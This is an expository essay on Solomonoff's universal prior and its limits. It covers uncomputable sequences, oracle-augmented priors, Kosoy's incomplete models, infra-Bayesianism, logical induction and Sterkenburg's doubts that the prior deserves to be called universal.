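In the 2009 exchange with Dai, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff's prior does not need to assume a computable universe. Its purpose is to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities to the universe. People may believe in uncomputable physics, but if their reasoning is computable, M already includes it.

Suppose a device prints the digits of Ω and we correctly guess that it does. We might verify the first few digits, but we have no way to calculate the millionth. If our method of prediction can be written as a 500-bit program, M's loss exceeds ours by at most 500 bits on any sequence. Every computable method loses at least n bits, minus a constant, on the first n digits of Ω. So our guess, though correct, does not help us predict the next digit.

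Sterkenburg compares this defence to Hans Reichenbach's justification of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will work, and tried to show instead that it succeeds whenever any method does. His rule convinced few people. M comes closer to this goal, at least when we measure success by log loss and compare M only with computable methods.

Counting wrong guesses gives a different result. Dai pointed out that on a sequence where each bit is the opposite of M's guess, M is never right, while a player who always guesses 0 is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that M's log loss on such a sequence still exceeds a coin flip's by only a finite amount, and asked for an example without an adversary.

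Dai proposed a betting game on a sequence of runs of ones, each followed by a single 0. The run lengths are the longest running times of halting programs of up to 1, 2, 4, 8, … bits. In each round, a bet on 1 pays a tiny fixed amount, such as 2^(−100) dollars, whatever the next bit is. A bet on 0 pays a dollar if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. The zeros are so rare and so hard to locate that a person who knows the definition will always bet on 1. A player who relies on M will bet on 0 whenever M gives it a high enough probability, as M may do when the current run is exactly twice as long as the last one. If the fixed payment is small enough, this happens in every run, and from some point on the bet on 0 always loses. The player falls behind the person who always bets on 1 by a total that grows without limit, though it is minute compared with the total winnings. So M's guarantee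 for log loss does not carry over to every kind of bet.

### A reasoner who owns the box

Yudkowsky's reply assumes that the reasoner is computable. Dai asks what would happen if people could augment themselves with uncomputable physics and think uncomputable thoughts.

A predictor with a halting oracle gets every bit of the halting indicator right, so M's total log loss on the first n bits is about log₂ n bits higher. The predictor can also find each digit of Ω with one oracle query. For the first digit, it constructs a program that adds up the weights of halting programs and stops if the total passes 1/2, then uses the oracle to check whether this program halts. If it halts, the digit is 1 and the next threshold is 3/4; otherwise, the digit is 0 and the next threshold is 1/4. M's total log loss on the first n digits is about n bits higher than this predictor's, so no constant bounds the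 gap.

Much of the gap closes if the data given to M include the oracle's answers. Suppose the odd bits of a sequence are the digits of Ω and the even bits are the halting indicator, with programs listed by length. Before the nth even bit, n digits of Ω have appeared, which is more than enough to compute that bit. M_norm learns the rule for computing the even bits from these digits because the rule produces an output at every even position of the actual sequence. It still loses about one bit on each digit of Ω. M_norm can therefore learn to use an oracle that it cannot predict, and Yudkowsky's reply holds as long as the oracle's answers are part of the data.

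### Building the oracle into the prior

We could also give the hypotheses access to a halting oracle. We define a prior M₁ as before, from the output of a universal machine fed with coin flips, except that this machine can query the oracle while it runs. If a k-bit program with access to the oracle can output a sequence, M₁'s total loss on that sequence is at most k bits. M₁ therefore learns every limit computable sequence, since the oracle can determine whether the current guess for a bit will ever change again. M₁ also dominates M, so its total loss exceeds M's by at most a constant.

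But the oracle can decide halting only for ordinary programs, not for programs that consult it, so M₁ has the same difficulties with simple sequences that are uncomputable even with the oracle.

| Sequence | M's loss on n bits | M₁'s loss on n bits |
|---|---|---|
| Halting indicator | log₂ n | bounded |
| Ω | n | bounded |
| Sequence built against M_norm | n | bounded |
| Halting indicator for programs with the oracle | proportional to n | log₂ n |
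| Halting probability for programs with the oracle | n | n |
| Sequence built against the normalised M₁ | n | n |

The table leaves out smaller terms and lists programs by length. M does much worse on the second halting indicator than on the first because some programs with the oracle look up a digit of Ω and halt only if it is 1. The number of Ω's digits we can read from the second indicator's first n bits is therefore proportional to n.

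M₁ is also harder to approximate than M. According to *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, no limit computable semimeasure dominates all limit computable probability measures. M₁ dominates them, so no program's estimates can converge to all of M₁'s values. In the 2009 exchange, Abram Demski compared M with a prior that, like M₁, is not limit computable, and suggested that one could defend M as the best we can do. He added that a theorem prover might partly approximate the stronger priors too.

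In 2005 Dai tried to cover all the levels of oracles at once by weighting each object according to its shortest description in formal set theory. This prior includes halting oracles of every level, but it gives no weight to a device that decides the truth of every statement of set theory, because Alfred Tarski's theorem shows that set theory cannot define its own truths. If it could, we could write a statement that is true exactly when it is not true. Other formal languages rich enough for arithmetic have the same limitation.

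Dai also gives a way to outdo any prior P. In a milder version with smaller numbers, for each n, a new prior gives at least 10^(−n) to the first object to which P gives less than 10^(−2n), and distributes the remaining probability in proportion to P. The new prior gives the nth of these objects more than 10^n times as much probability as P does, so P does not dominate it, even though defining the new prior takes only one more step than defining P.

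In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai asks for either a method that gives some weight to a truth-deciding device for every formal language or a good reason to give such devices no weight. A commenter replied that the request has no stable meaning, because no language in any collection can define the truths of the whole collection.

### Hypotheses that leave some bits open

The hypotheses in M and M₁ have to assign probabilities to every bit, including bits that the pattern of interest does not constrain. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) drops this requirement. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability measures, which means that any mixture of two members is also a member. One such set contains every measure under which all the even bits are 0. The odd bits are coin flips under one member and copy the halting indicator under another. The model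 is true if the set contains the actual source, so it does not have to specify how the odd bits behave.

We can't apply Bayes' rule directly to such a set, because the set gives no definite probability to the odd bits we have seen. Kosoy instead uses imaginary gamblers, who bet against a forecaster at odds that are fair according to its forecast. The forecaster takes all their strategies into account and chooses a forecast at which the gamblers as a group cannot make a profit, whatever happens next. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a forecast exists. Each gambler has a limited budget, so the others can lose only a limited amount to any one of them, and no gambler can win without limit.

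A toy market with two gamblers shows how this works. At each even position, they trade tickets that pay $1 if the next bit is 0. The ticket price, p, is also the forecast probability of a 0. One gambler backs the rule that even bits are 0 and buys 1 − p tickets. The other, a sceptic, thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely and sells p − 1/2 tickets. At a price of 3/4, each trades a quarter of a ticket, so the two together can neither gain nor lose. When the bit is 0, the backer of the rule gains 6.25 cents from the sceptic. After 16 such positions, the sceptic has lost $1. If the sceptic's whole budget was $1, the sceptic has to stop, and the forecast must then be 1 so that the remaining gambler can't profit.

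The backer of the rule doesn't bet at odd positions and so can't lose money there, whereas the hypothesis *even zeros* in the earlier mixture lost weight on the odd bits.

For other incomplete models, the gambler needs a bet that is favourable under every measure in the set. If the forecast lies outside the set, the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that such a bet exists, much as we can always draw a line between a convex shape and a point outside it. The gambler bets only when the expected gain is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk and earlier bets are nearly settled. If the forecast kept returning to some fixed distance outside the set, this gambler would almost surely win an unlimited amount. The forecaster's choices prevent such winnings.

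Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every true model on the list. This holds even if an adversary chooses the source from those a model allows, in response to the forecasts. The convergence covers only a limited stretch of the future. If each even bit repeats the one before it, the forecast probability that the tenth pair from now will match tends to 1, as it does for any other fixed distance. Bayesian learning of a complete hypothesis would guarantee this for all future pairs together, but Kosoy's theorem does not. Kosoy also gives no rate of convergence and does not analyse how much computation the forecaster needs.

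M_norm already learns every partial pattern that a total computable rule describes, so incomplete models add little for those patterns. They add more when the pattern is random, as when the odd-numbered bits are fair coin flips and an adversary chooses the rest. Whether M_norm learns this pattern is still an open question. Kosoy's forecaster learns it with probability one if its list includes the set of all measures that make each odd-numbered bit a fair coin flip given the earlier bits.

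Incomplete models can also restrict probabilities without fixing them. Kosoy describes a noisy sensor that, 30% of the time, gives one of its three possible readings uniformly at random. Each reading therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is measuring. M has no single hypothesis that specifies only these lower bounds.

Giving a forecaster a longer list of models does not avoid Putnam's argument, because no model on the list can assign probability 1 to the sequence built against that forecaster.

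Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, extends incomplete models from forecasts to decisions. Its agents choose the action with the best worst-case expected result over a convex set of measures. Suppose such an agent knows only that the even bits are 0. It values a ticket that pays $1 if the next even bit is 0 at $1. It values a ticket on an odd bit at nothing, whether the bet is on 0 or 1, because the ticket loses under some measure in the set. The theory also generalises the sets to record what the agent would have gained if events had gone differently, which keeps its later choices consistent with its earlier plans.

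### Betting on mathematical statements

Kosoy adapted the betting construction from *Logical Induction* (2016), which concerns probabilities for mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Each day a market sets a price between 0 and 1 for each statement, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven statements. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited loss. The paper constructs a program that meets this condition. The price of each statement converges, because a trader could exploit endless swings by buying low and selling high.

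The limiting prices also yield a prior over bit sequences if the language gains new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, where bₙ means that the nth bit is 1, and there are no axioms about them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states that the limiting probability of any string is at least a fixed fraction of M's value for it. The limit therefore dominates M, and every upper bound on M's loss also applies to the limit, with a different constant. The limit is also a true probability measure, so it loses no probability to programs that stop writing.

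M does not dominate this limit in return. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the limit gives positive probability to the sequences that encode completions of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers), while M does not. A completion labels every statement in the language of arithmetic true or false, consistently with the axioms, and no program can output one. The limit gives these sequences positive probability because logical inductors do so for every consistent set of statements that a program can list. One such set contains, for each n, the statement that bₙ is 1 exactly when the nth statement of arithmetic is true.

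This result does not show that the limit gives positive probability to the halting indicator. If a program halts, the axioms prove that it does, but they leave the question open for some programs that run forever. Some completions of the axioms therefore include the false statement that such a program halts. The limit is also limit computable, so it cannot dominate all limit computable measures, and it fails on some limit computable sequence, just as M_norm does.

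The daily prices may be more useful than the limit because a program can compute them. If a fast program generates theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if its proof takes far longer to find. Similarly, if a fast program generates programs that halt, the market learns to predict that they halt, often long before it could run them to the end. For programs that never halt, *Logical Induction* proves only that the market learns to predict that they will run for a very long time. The theorems about M give no such guarantees because they don't account for how long a prediction takes to compute.

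### Whether M deserves to be called universal

Sterkenburg thinks that no method deserves to be called universal. If we call M universal because it learns every computable source, we assume that nature produces only computable data, and he finds this assumption hard to evaluate. If we call it universal because no possible method does much better, we have to say which methods are possible. The natural answer is the computable ones, but M is not computable.

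If computability does not matter, Sterkenburg sees no reason to prefer M to a plain mixture of all computable probability measures, whose predictions for 0 and 1 always add up to one. This mixture can match some of M's best results if it weights each measure by the length of its shortest description. For example, the first n bits of the halting indicator, followed by zeros, form a computable sequence that takes about log₂ n bits to describe, so the mixture's loss on those n bits is also about log₂ n. But the definition of the mixture depends on which programs give an answer for every string, and even a halting oracle cannot decide that. A program can, however, approximate M from below.

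Some defenders might call M the best compromise between covering many hypotheses and being computable. Sterkenburg replies that we could just as well say it fails at both. He also doubts the advice to build practical methods that approximate M, because any computable method approximates M for some choice of universal machine. He recommends examining a learning method's assumptions about its data.

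M is universal in a narrower, mathematical sense, because it dominates every member of its own class, the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Sterkenburg accepts this result, but he does not find it natural to treat that class as all possible prediction methods.
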